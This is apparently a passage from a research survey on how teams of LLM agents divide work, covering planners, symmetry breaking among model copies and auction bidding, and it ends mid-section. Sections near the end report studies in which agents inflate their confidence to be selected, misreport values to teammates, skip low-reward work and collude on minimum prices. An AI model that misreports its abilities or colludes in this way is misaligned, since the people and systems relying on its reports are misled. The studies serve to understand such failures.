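The experiment is stronger evidence against fixed assignments than against planners, because a planner that read the early findings could also have moved agents to better places. Mistakes also do unusually little harm in a search for flaws, since an agent that misses one does not break anything a teammate has built. In Anthropic's game-building test, where agents did depend on each other's code, making one agent the chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were bad either way.

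### A team that learns to organise itself

People wrote the planners' instructions in all these tests. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to run a team. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board. After each task, every agent receives the same reward for the team's result, regardless of what it contributed. A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

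The team assigned roles differently as training progressed. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires. The share of runs that included a review rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The share of opening plans that gave each specialist a component to build fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share organised around building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 per cent.

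Training moved away from giving each agent its own component, even though that is the obvious way to avoid overlap. The lead engineers did more of the building than anyone else and spent only 6.5 per cent of their actions on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the other specialists, so they were not really managers. The others read the lead's work log 15 times as often as they read another teammate's, so in practice much of the team coordinated around the lead's visible work.

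The design put a chief executive at the head of every team, so training could not have produced a team without one. The model also lost reward if it hired fewer agents than its budget allowed. The trained teams of eight did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and their scores were 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. A single agent that used as many tokens recovered about four fifths of the gains, but took three times as long. The teams did not help on the coding benchmarks, and on one of these, Terminal-Bench, the score fell from 48.3 to 41.6 per cent. Two models without this training mostly did worse as a team than alone, so a capable model does not necessarily manage a team well.

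### Where a planner fails

Suppose a planner needs two minutes to write each task and a worker needs twenty to complete it. One planner can then keep at most ten workers busy. The planner must also fit the state of the whole project into its context window. Subplanners relieve both problems, but they can duplicate or undo each other's work, as Cursor's did. A checker can become a bottleneck too. Cursor's team removed an agent that had to approve and merge the work of hundreds of others, because the workers could resolve most conflicts themselves.

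Delay matters most when the situation changes quickly. *ROAR* (2026) tested models that control several players in a shooting game. One model that saw everything and moved every player did much better than separate agents when the game waited for each turn. The advantage shrank at a limit of 250 milliseconds and mostly disappeared at 40 milliseconds. Software repairs allow far more time than that, so the web shop's planner would be too slow only if the team grew large.

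A planner's mistakes also reach everyone. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) makes this point about robot teams, whose coordination under a central planner is only as good as the central model. If each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the tax rules, one mistake is much more likely than ten. If they all follow one planner with the same 5 per cent chance, they are all right or wrong together. Copies of one model may share mistakes even without a planner, so the real difference is probably smaller. The planner's wrong decisions are at least consistent, and the shop can correct them in one place if someone notices early.

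All the planners in these tests worked towards one goal. In the tax dispute, a planner that received both departments' orders could spot the conflict before anyone changed a price, but could resolve it only if both departments had agreed to accept its decision. A manager can arrange that within one company. On an open-source project, agents submit changes on behalf of people who have never met, may not want to reveal their plans and have no reason to accept assignments from a stranger's planner. The project's maintainers can reject a change, but only after an agent has done the work.

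## Whether copies of one model can choose different tasks

Copies of one model that read the same instructions and the same task list tend to reach the same conclusion about what to do. A planner can still assign ten identical agents ten different repairs. Without a planner, something else has to make the agents differ, whether they divide tasks using thresholds, traces or auctions.

### Why identical agents stay identical

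Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, studied this problem in anonymous networks, where the processors have no names and all run the same program. According to *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021), Angluin proved that in networks with certain symmetries, no deterministic program (one that makes no random choices) can elect a leader, which means giving exactly one processor a special position.

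Suppose four processors form a ring, run the same program and start in the same state. In the first round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and finish the round in the same state. The *Leader Election* lecture notes prove by induction that this holds after every round. So if one processor declares itself the leader, the other three do so at the same moment.

The web shop's agents face a similar obstacle. If ten identical agents could settle on ten different repairs, the one that took the date repair would be a leader, which the argument rules out. Zou and colleagues proved a version of this result for agents that all follow one shared rule, as the agents in Waggle do. In a deterministic run, interchangeable agents stay interchangeable until something about the task, the network, their history or a random number distinguishes them.

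Language models usually pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two copies can therefore give different answers to the same question. But they draw from the same probabilities, which limits how reliably they can avoid choosing the same task.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculated the limit. If N agents each choose one of K tasks, independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

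(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

The limit holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature, and the agents reach it only if each is equally likely to choose any remaining task. Ten agents choosing among thirty repairs therefore have at most an 18 per cent chance of a round without duplicates. To clear the list in three rounds, they must also avoid duplicates when twenty repairs remain and again when ten remain. Their chance of doing so in all three rounds is at most about four in a million.

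Occasional duplicates would be tolerable, but the agents may all prefer the same repair. If each agent picks the date repair with probability 0.6 and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 29, the team covers 4.8 different repairs on average. It would cover 8.6 on average if each agent chose evenly among all 30, and only one if all ten picked the date repair.

When there is only one task, the agents can decide at random whether to act. If each of N agents acts with probability p, the chance that exactly one does so is

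N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

The chance that exactly one agent takes the task is highest at p = 1/N. For ten agents it is then 39 per cent, the same as with the best common threshold, and it falls towards 1/e, or 37 per cent, as the team grows. A single round of independent choices therefore fails more often than it succeeds, even with the best probability.

### How similar the choices are

Copies of one model often have strong shared preferences. Eighteen of Anthropic's thirty game-building agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other,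 so the ability to communicate was not enough to make them choose different projects.

These examples are striking, but they are not measured rates, and agents can choose the same branch name without duplicating a task. Copies can also become different as they work. The 45 agents in the search for security flaws learned to specialise in particular kinds of discovery, probably because each built up a different history. The risk of duplication is probably highest at the start, when the agents have read the same things and done nothing yet.

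*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how copies choose when they cannot communicate. The researchers ran about 53,000 single-round games with 13 models, and told each copy that the others were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone.

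Reasoning alike helped in games where both players gain by making the same choice, but it hurt many of the smaller, openly available models in games where the players gain by choosing differently. Several of these models scored below −0.5. For example, if two players each choose A or B and earn a point only when they differ, random choices differ half the time, which corresponds to a score of 0. A score of −0.5 means the players differ only a quarter of the time.

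The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well even when the players had to make different choices. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no number to break the tie, but they also describe querying the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts contained these labels, a capable model could have used them to take different parts, and the good scores would not be evidence that copies can differ without labels.

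Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six agents and three possible actions, nearly every model scored below the Nash benchmark in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether those would do better.

### Getting out of a loop

In a longer task, agents can notice that they keep making the same choice. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and had each choose one of two colours, with the aim that neighbours would differ. Because the number of agents is odd, the best possible result is one pair of matching neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch at once, they will all match again in the next round.

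The agents saw their own and their neighbours' earlier colours and could keep private notes. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting state and 100 means the best possible result throughout, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 57.5 and 72.5, depending on the size of the ring. The small model GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5 on every ring. A simple program that updated each colour with a probability of 0.3 scored between 75 and 83.2, so a well-chosen random rule was more effective than o3's reasoning. But o3 was steadier and almost never increased the number of conflicts.

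The o3 agents escaped the loop by writing themselves a rule to wait a turn before switching colours. Waiting doesn't help if all the agents wait equally long and then switch together. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and this difference broke the loop. The difference probably arose from randomness in the models' output, which led some agents to come up with the rule sooner than others.

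Parsaee and colleagues also ran a few trials with newer models. GPT-5.1 found a more dependable solution that used the agents' identification numbers. When a conflict repeated, the agent with the smallest number would switch and the others would stay. Models can thus discover a tie-breaking rule for themselves, but they need something that distinguishes the agents, such as an identification number.

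### Too many agents at one server

Sometimes several agents can do the same thing, but not all of them can. Suppose four of the web shop's agents want to use a test server that can run only two jobs at once. This is a version of the El Farol problem, in which people decide independently whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested this with four agents and a capacity of two. In each round, the agents chose whether to go after seeing how many had gone in previous recent rounds. Demand exceeded capacity in 72.5 per cent of rounds with larger models and in 53.8 per cent with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the figure would have been 31.25 per cent.

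Coin tossing is a hard benchmark to match because the rules gave the agents a reason to go more often than a coin toss would send them. An agent earned a point by going when there was room or by staying away when there wasn't. If each agent chooses at random and cares only about its own points, the equilibrium is to go about 65 per cent of the time, and demand then exceeds capacity in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did roughly as well as these players, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson warn that the two groups may also have differed in their personality prompts and in how the experiment added randomness.

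In games with three agents and one place, demand exceeded capacity in 25 per cent of rounds when all the agents had a cautious personality prompt, and in 89 per cent when all had an optimistic one. The optimistic agents' choices were barely correlated with one another from round to round. They overloaded the bar because they all tended to go almost every time. This suggests that a team can fail without agents copying or predicting each other, because one prompt has given them all the same bias.

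### One label and a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how to get copies to choose different tasks. In their main test, two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets, and they chose at the same time without communicating. In some episodes the agents had to divide the targets, because if both chose the same one, neither got it. In others they had to choose the same target to collect it. Mixed episodes contained both kinds of target. The team succeeded only if it collected all eight.

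Yuan and colleagues compared several sets of instructions. Under ReAct, each agent was to take the most useful action. Under Theory of Mind, it was to predict its teammate's choice and respond to it. Under their own method, Theory of Scene, it was to work out from the situation whether the team should divide the targets or choose together, and then take the part that fitted its role. All the agents ran the same model, and their prompts differed only in one line, which named one agent the leader and the other the follower.

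| Success rate | Divide | Choose together | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Theory of Mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

An agent does not predict a copy of itself well when the copy is making the same prediction. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both avoid it and may collide on the blue one. When the agents had to divide the targets, their predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time.

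The label and the rule were both necessary. A label without instructions for using it did not help. In a test at temperature 0, agents that knew they were leader or follower but had no such instructions never managed to divide all the targets. Yuan and colleagues then kept the Theory of Scene instructions and varied the label. These are the success rates when the agents had to divide the targets:

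| Label | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 or A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader or follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Without a label, the models failed because they kept favouring the same targets, and a higher temperature did little to change that. Two agents that instead picked at random, with equal probability, among the remaining targets would collect all eight within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time, nearly matching Theory of Scene. Random choice would have done badly, however, when the agents had to choose together.

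### What it costs to make copies differ

The simplest remedy is to give the agents **fixed identities**. The script that starts the web shop's agents can number them from 1 to 10, and they can follow a common rule in which agent 1 takes repairs 1, 11 and 21, agent 2 takes repairs 2, 12 and 22, and so on. If all repairs take equally long, the team finishes the list in three rounds with no duplicates. The team is still decentralized in the sense that no program assigns all the tasks, but such a rigid rule works much like a plan made in advance. If agent 4 crashes, no other agent takes over its three repairs unless the rule covers that case.

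The agents must also apply the rule to the same list. When Yuan and colleagues showed two agents the targets in different orders, Theory of Scene still divided the targets between them in 99.3 per cent of episodes, but its success rate in mixed episodes fell to between 80 and 84 per cent. An ordinary program can sort the list by task number before any agent reads it.

**Random draws** don't require the agents to be numbered, but they should come from a program outside the model, which an agent can easily do by running a line of code. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* describes a way to pick one agent for a single task. Each of the *a* agents still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. If there is one candidate, it wins. If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, the same agents try again. In a large team this takes 2.44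 rounds on average. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that no fixed number of rounds can guarantee a winner, because the agents might keep drawing the same numbers.

Sharing the draws is faster when there are many tasks. Each agent publishes one random number. The agent with the highest number takes the first repair, the agent with the next highest takes the second, and so on. Ten agents cover ten repairs this way instead of 8.6. With six-digit numbers, the chance that any two agents draw the same one is about 1 in 22,000. The method is fully decentralized and requires only one short message per agent, but all agents must see the same set of numbers. It also ignores skill, so the agent that knows the tax code may be assigned to fix the date.

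Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built this idea into a controller for teams of identical simulated agents, which were not language models. At each step, an agent attended only to teammates whose random numbers were higher than its own. In a game where two agents had to choose opposite actions, the team always succeeded, while controllers without this ranking succeeded about half the time. The randomness helped because it gave the agents a shared ranking. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with unstructured noise in a simulated battle, the team won no games.

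Staggered starts let each agent see which tasks earlier agents have chosen. Patil and colleagues point out that truly identical agents would need random numbers to agree on who goes first. But in practice the script that starts the agents can set the order without assigning any tasks, or each agent can wait for a random time. Suppose ten agents start at random moments within ten minutes, and a claim on a task becomes visible after one second. The chance that no two agents start within a second of each other is about 86 per cent. The average delay is five minutes, which is small for repairs that take hours.

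**Using different models** helps only modestly. Yuan and colleagues replaced one of two identical agents with an agent running Gemma, a model from another company. With the ReAct instructions, the success rate for dividing the targets rose from 40.7 to 53.3 per cent. Different models can still choose the same obvious task, and a team of ten would need many models to avoid having several copies of one. Some of those models would be weaker or more expensive than the best one. The team remains decentralized, though, and models with different weaknesses may be useful for other reasons.

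**Different contexts** can have a larger effect with almost no extra effort. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list of targets for one of the two agents, ReAct's success rate at choosing different targets rose from 40.7 to 94.7 per cent. Its success rate at choosing the same target fell from 96.7 per cent to zero, so the change is suitable only when the agents should divide the work. The web shop could shuffle the list separately for each agent. This would help when the agents choose whatever comes first, but probably not when one repair is plainly the most urgent.

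Giving the agents different instructions can also lead them to choose different tasks, but less reliably. When the first agent followed ReAct and the second followed Theory of Mind, they divided all the targets in 97.3 per cent of episodes. When the two agents swapped instructions, they did so in only 74 per cent, about the same as two Theory of Mind agents. Somebody also has to decide which agent gets which instructions, which amounts to giving each agent a fixed identity.

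### Thresholds, traces and auctions among copies

Response thresholds depend most on random draws from outside the model and on fixed identities, since very unequal thresholds effectively act as fixed identities. Different contexts help only after practice has lowered some agents' thresholds for certain tasks.

If all the agents look before any of them has left a trace, traces cannot lead them to different tasks. The natural remedy is to stagger the starts, so that the second agent reads a trace left by the first. The repository can also break the tie by accepting only one of several simultaneous claims, as it did for Carlini's agents. But if the nine agents that fail to claim the date repair all try to claim the rounding repair next, and the losers continue in the same way, the team makes 55 claims to assign ten repairs. Shuffling each agent's list would avoid most of the failed claims.

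Auctions handle identical agents better than other methods do, because an auctioneer can break a tie between equal bids by choosing the first bid to arrive, the lowest agent number or a random bidder. Without an auctioneer, all the agents must apply the same tie-breaking rule to the same bids, or two of them may each conclude that they have won. Such a rule prevents duplicate work, but equal bids don't show which agent would do the task best. An auction is therefore worth holding only when agents differ in context or ability; otherwise it chooses no better than a random draw and adds overhead.

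Rising prices can also lead copies to choose different tasks if they bid in turn. Suppose agents A and B would each need 2 hours for the date repair and 3 for the rounding repair. Under Bertsekas's method with ε = 0.1, A takes the date repair and raises its price to 1.1. B's total for the date repair is now 3.1, compared with 3 for the rounding repair, so B takes the rounding repair. If A and B bid at the same moment, however, they make the same bid for the date repair, and the auction needs a tie-breaking rule.

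## Whether agents' bids and self-assessments can be trusted

Numbering the agents or having them draw random numbers can prevent ten copies from all taking on the same repair, but neither method accounts for which agent would do it best. Response thresholds and auctions can take this into account, but only if agents judge their own abilities accurately. In an auction, they must also report that judgement honestly.

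An agent's bid may be inaccurate because the agent misjudges its own ability, or because it deliberately misstates that ability to win or avoid a task. A record of past results can correct many misjudgments, but an agent that bids strategically also needs a reason to be honest.

### Robots that misjudge their position

In *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation*, Kalra and Martinoli (2006) simulated robots that had to reach events, such as broken machines in a factory. The arena measured 100 by 100 units and always contained 20 events, because a new event appeared whenever a robot handled one.

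In the auction, each idle robot bid its distance to the nearest free event, and the closest robot won first. In the threshold version, the robots sent no messages. Each robot headed for the event with the strongest stimulus, calculated as 1 divided by the event's distance from the robot, if that stimulus exceeded the robot's threshold.

When the robots knew exactly where they were, teams using auctions always handled more events and travelled less than teams using thresholds. Kalra and Martinoli then added random error to each robot's estimate of its own position. Both methods got worse, and once the error had a standard deviation of about 8 units, they handled the same number of events. Teams using auctions still travelled somewhat less when there were at least as many robots as events. But with 40 robots and 20 events, auctions required about 800 bids and 800 award notices per round, while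 thresholds required no messages. Kalra and Martinoli concluded that auctions are usually not worth their overhead unless the information is accurate.

An error of eight units is large even in an arena of that size, because a robot's nearest event was only about 12 units away on average. An auction does better than thresholds because it compares bids, and errors this large often reverse the order of the bids.

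A language model agent has to base its bid on estimates of its chance of success and its cost, not on a measured distance. These estimates may be much less accurate than a robot's estimate of its position. The robots' errors were also random, so a different robot gained from them each time, whereas an agent that always overrates itself gains an advantage in every auction.

### Predicting success on long tasks

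In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The last column of the table shows how well the estimates made before the work separated tasks the model solved from tasks it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

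| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | Separation before the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 |

An auction depends on agents' advance estimates, which were barely better than chance. Gemini's estimates averaged 99 per cent, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard repairs.

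More recent models are still overconfident, and weaker ones more so. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. Adding these errors to the models' actual success rates gives average predictions of about 86, 77 and 80 per cent. An auctioneer that relied on these predictions would rank the strongest model first but prefer Qwen to Tmax, although Tmax solved 55 per cent of the tasks and Qwen only 42. On one task, GLM and Qwen both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. If the auctioneer broke the tie on price, it would probably choose Qwen, since small models are cheaper to run.

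Agents can learn from failure to be more cautious, but this does not necessarily make them better at choosing tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed, and the model could solve about half of the tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Where profits rose, the main reason was that models accepted fewer contracts, as they became only slightly better at recognising which tasks they could do.

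The evidence suggests that an agent that misjudges a repair beforehand cannot be relied on to notice halfway through that it is failing and return the task. Barkan and colleagues found that, on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the agent watching Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence in 97 per cent of cases, but its confidence fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise concludes that early signs of uncertainty cannot predict failure in long research tasks. An auctioneer should therefore judge progress by test results, as the watching robot in Gerkey and Matarić's experiment judged it by whether the box moved.

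The learning rule for thresholds needs a similar correction, because it lowers an agent's threshold for a task each time the agent does that task, whether or not the work is good. A software agent that kept failing at tax repairs would become more and more likely to take them on. Its threshold should fall only when its repairs pass the tests.

### One agent that wins every repair

Suppose the web shop gives each repair to the agent that states the highest chance of success. Nine agents say 70 per cent but succeed 80 per cent of the time. The tenth says 95 per cent but succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If agents may hold any number of repairs, the tenth wins all thirty and completes 15 on average. The other nine would have completed 24 on average.

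Limiting each agent to one repair at a time would prevent most of this loss. Over three rounds, the overconfident agent would get three repairs and the others 27, for an average of 23.1 successes. The limit works here because many repairs are open at once. If only one were open at a time, the overconfident agent would win it whenever that agent was free.

Overconfidence does less harm when all agents share it. If all ten add 20 points to their true chances of success, the best agent still bids highest. But the shop may start repairs that nobody can finish, and agents that compare their own confidence with a fixed threshold will volunteer too often.

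*MarketBench* shows how far apart the bids of equally able models can be. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6 per cent of 93 programming tasks, but predicted 92.9 and 63.2 per cent. In a simulated auction, each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1, and it faced a penalty of $2 if it failed. With a stated chance of success p, the lowest bid at which it expected to break even was

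bid = (cost of running the model + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Without running costs, Gemini's average prediction gives a bid of about $0.15, and GPT-5.2's gives $1.16, which is above any possible maximum. Gemini won 84.6 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent. Gemini also earned the most, so underconfidence was the more expensive mistake in this case. Both models badly underestimated their running costs. Gemini predicted it would use 1,801 tokens per task but used 55,969.

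The researchers then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The average predicted success rate rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual rate of 79 per cent. But average profit hardly changed, because a model can predict its overall success rate accurately and still mispredict which tasks it will fail.

They also ran a live market on 50 tasks. It solved 23, compared with 27 when a language model assigned the same workers centrally and 28 when the bidders knew their own records. But an earlier run of nearly the same market solved 29, so these differences could be due to chance.

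### Replacing stated confidence with a track record

The system in *Agora* corrects each bid before comparing it with others. A planner first splits a problem into parts, and each candidate model gives its confidence for each part as a number between 0 and 1. A program then looks up how often that model was right on similar tasks when it gave a similar confidence. If a model has been right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence was about 0.9, the program replaces 0.9 with a figure close to 0.6. Where tests can show whether an answer was correct, the program can keep adjusting the correction during use.

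The corrected confidence p and the model's cost C, on a scale from 0 to 1, give the bid:

bid = p^γ − βC

The exponent γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes differences between high confidences matter less. β sets the weight of cost. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, a model with confidence p = 0.8 and cost C = 0.9 bids 0.71 and loses to a model with p = 0.75 and C = 0.2, which bids 0.73. With β = 0.001, the setting for the main results, the first model wins.

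The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), scientific programming (SciCode), questions about figures in research papers (SPIQA), and math problems that include images (MathVision). Two models competed in each test.

| Test | Better model alone | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
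| MMLU-Pro | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With uncorrected bids, the auction did worse than the better model alone in four of the five tests. Correcting the bids improved every result, but the gain on AIME was only one more correct answer out of 30 problems.

The gain on MMLU-Pro needs more caution. Splitting the questions into parts raised the score to 70.0 per cent before any auction took place. Another 1.2 points came from telling the system during the test which answers were right, which is rarely possible in real use. The auction with correction from past data added only 0.7 points.

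The largest gain was on SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. The first found the right figure 85.4 per cent of the time and the second 67.3 per cent, but the second reasoned better about the figures. The auction sent most of the searching to the first model and about a third of the reasoning to the second.

Correcting agents' stated confidence against their track record would help less if the agents were copies of one model. Copies share a track record, so two that state the same confidence for the same repair get the same correction, even if one has just read the code that calculates tax. The correction would still help the web shop decide whether a repair is worth attempting. To choose between copies, the shop would need a record for each agent, including what it has recently read and repaired.

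### Exaggerating to be chosen

An agent's track record is a useful guide to its stated confidence only if that confidence means the same thing from one task to the next. This may stop being true once the agent realises that its answer decides which agent gets the task.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held each agent's answer and evidence fixed, then asked again for its confidence under different reward rules. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their average reported confidence rose by 22 percentage points, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents moved their report past the cutoff for selection.

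A common remedy is to pay for accuracy as well. With a stated confidence r and a result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent receives

score = 1 − (r − y)²

Suppose an agent is scored on how accurately it reports its chance of success. If its true chance is 0.6, an honest report scores 0.76 on average and a report of 0.7 scores 0.75, so honesty is best when the score is the only reward. But if the agent must report at least 0.65 to be chosen, and being chosen is worth an extra 0.05, exaggerating lowers its average score by 0.01 and gains it 0.05. In the experiment, adding such a score reduced the rise in confidence to 7 points, but 51.6 per cent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

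*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) distinguished deliberate misreporting from mistaken self-assessment by telling a model its true chance of success on each task. The model earned a fee whenever a user gave it the task, even if it then failed. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

In both experiments the agents gained from being chosen. The web shop's agents have only been told to clear the list, so an agent that overstates its ability gains nothing and may delay the job. The shop could give agents a motive to overstate their ability by rewarding them for the number of repairs they win.

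An agent may misreport information even when its personal goal is secondary to the team's. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one agent had the values of several places to explore and reported them to a teammate, which chose first. The reporting agent's instructions put the team's score first and its own second. It misreported 56.2 per cent of the values on average, often by a single point.

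Agents can also hold back from work that offers little reward. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave three reward-seeking agents five rounds to divide three necessary steps among themselves. The team failed in nine of 18 runs, including all three runs in which two of the steps paid very little for the time they took. The test did not use a growing stimulus or a rising payment to draw agents to the neglected steps.

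### When honest bidding pays

A second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, gives bidders a reason to be honest. The lowest bid for a repair wins, but the winner receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. Suppose agent A needs 3 hours and the lowest rival bid is 5. If A bids 3 or 4, it wins and receives 5 hours of credit, a gain of 2. If it bids 6, it loses the repair and gains nothing. If the lowest rival bid is 2 instead, A could win by bidding 1, but it would receive 2 hours of credit for 3 hours of work.

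A cannot do better than bid its true cost, whatever the rival does. A's bid affects only whether it wins, and the rival's bid sets the payment. If winners received their own bids instead, A would want to bid just under 5.

This argument covers a single repair, but the web shop has thirty, and they affect each other. Suppose A needs 3 hours for either of two tax repairs but only 4 hours for both, because it has to read the tax code only once. The first repair then adds 1 hour to A's work if A also wins the second, and 3 hours if it doesn't, so its best bid on the first depends on whether it expects to win the later auction for the second. Agents could instead bid on every combination of repairs, with payments that extend the second-price rule, but thirty repairs have more than a billion combinations.

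Agents may also collude when bidding is repeated. An agent that loses one round can bid again in the next, so agents may gain by taking turns winning and keeping their bids high. The rule protects against a single dishonest bidder but not against collusion.

The payments must also matter to the agents. When one company owns all ten agents, the payments only move credit between its own accounts. An agent that stops running when the list is clear has no use for the hours it has earned, and the company, rather than the agent, pays for the computing when a task overruns. Agents that share the company's goal have no reason to lie, so they don't need the payments, and credit that can't be spent won't make other agents honest. Payments make more sense when different companies supply the agents and bear their costs.

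Zhou and colleagues designed payments for this kind of setting. Their method cancels the reward for being chosen, charges each agent for the value it displaces, and scores its confidence against randomly checked results. When agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8 per cent crossed the cutoff under this method, compared with 75.3 per cent under simple scoring. Under a simpler method without the charge, 2.1 per cent crossed it, but that method reproduced the honest selection more often (92.5 against 85.5 per cent of cases).

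Zhou and colleagues leave collusion and rewards from outside the system for future work. Their method also checks some agents that were not chosen, which is possible because every agent has already produced an answer. In the web shop, checking a losing bid would require the loser to do the repair too, so the shop would have to duplicate work to discourage dishonest bids.

No payment rule can correct an agent's honest mistake about its own costs. The auctions in *MarketBench* used second-price logic, so each model's best choice was to bid its true cost, but the models' cost estimates were inaccurate.

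### Agents that agree on prices

Anthropic tested whether agents compete. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they had no direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

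The agreed minimum prices are clearer evidence of collusion than the equal prices, since sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price, at or just above cost, when they compete. Huang and colleagues found collusion less often in a similar game. Three sellers with costs of 10 could message each other for ten rounds, and prices rose or stayed high in only four of 15 runs. Three of those four were among the five runs whose prompts described the sellers as patient and interested in long-term rewards.

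These games suggest that bidders with separate profits may not compete, and that a public list of bids can help them avoid competing. They are weaker evidence about a team with a common goal, because the sellers had instructions to seek their own profit. The sellers also had identical costs, whereas a task auction is meant to find the agent with the lowest cost. If colluding agents all doubled their bids, the shop would pay too much but still choose the right agent, whereas if they all asked for the same number of hours, it could no longer tell which of them knew the tax code. Sealed bids would remove the public list, but copies of one model might still settle on the same high bid without communicating.

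### Detecting a false report

Anthropic also tested whether an agent notices that a teammate is giving it false information. The agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

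Newer models did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. But more suspicion does not always help. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one member knew each decisive fact. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So an agent that correctly traces the web shop's rounding errors to the price format, and reports this honestly, may still fail to convince the others.

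It was possible to pass the scout test because several scouts reported on the same things. Agents can check many traces in a repository in a similar way. If one agent leaves a note that the date repair is finished, any other agent can run the tests. A bid is harder to check because no teammate independently knows how long the bidder will need. The shop can compare a bid with the result only after awarding the repair, and it never learns whether the losing bids were accurate.

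## Whether shared records of claims and finished work prevent duplication

Whether an agent is working on a task or has finished it is a fact, unlike a bid, and a team can keep such facts in a record that every agent reads. But the record cannot give agents full knowledge of their teammates' work, because that work may change between when an agent reads the record and when it acts, and because an entry may describe a task badly.

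### From the first check to expiry

In the web shop, the date repair would go through these steps:

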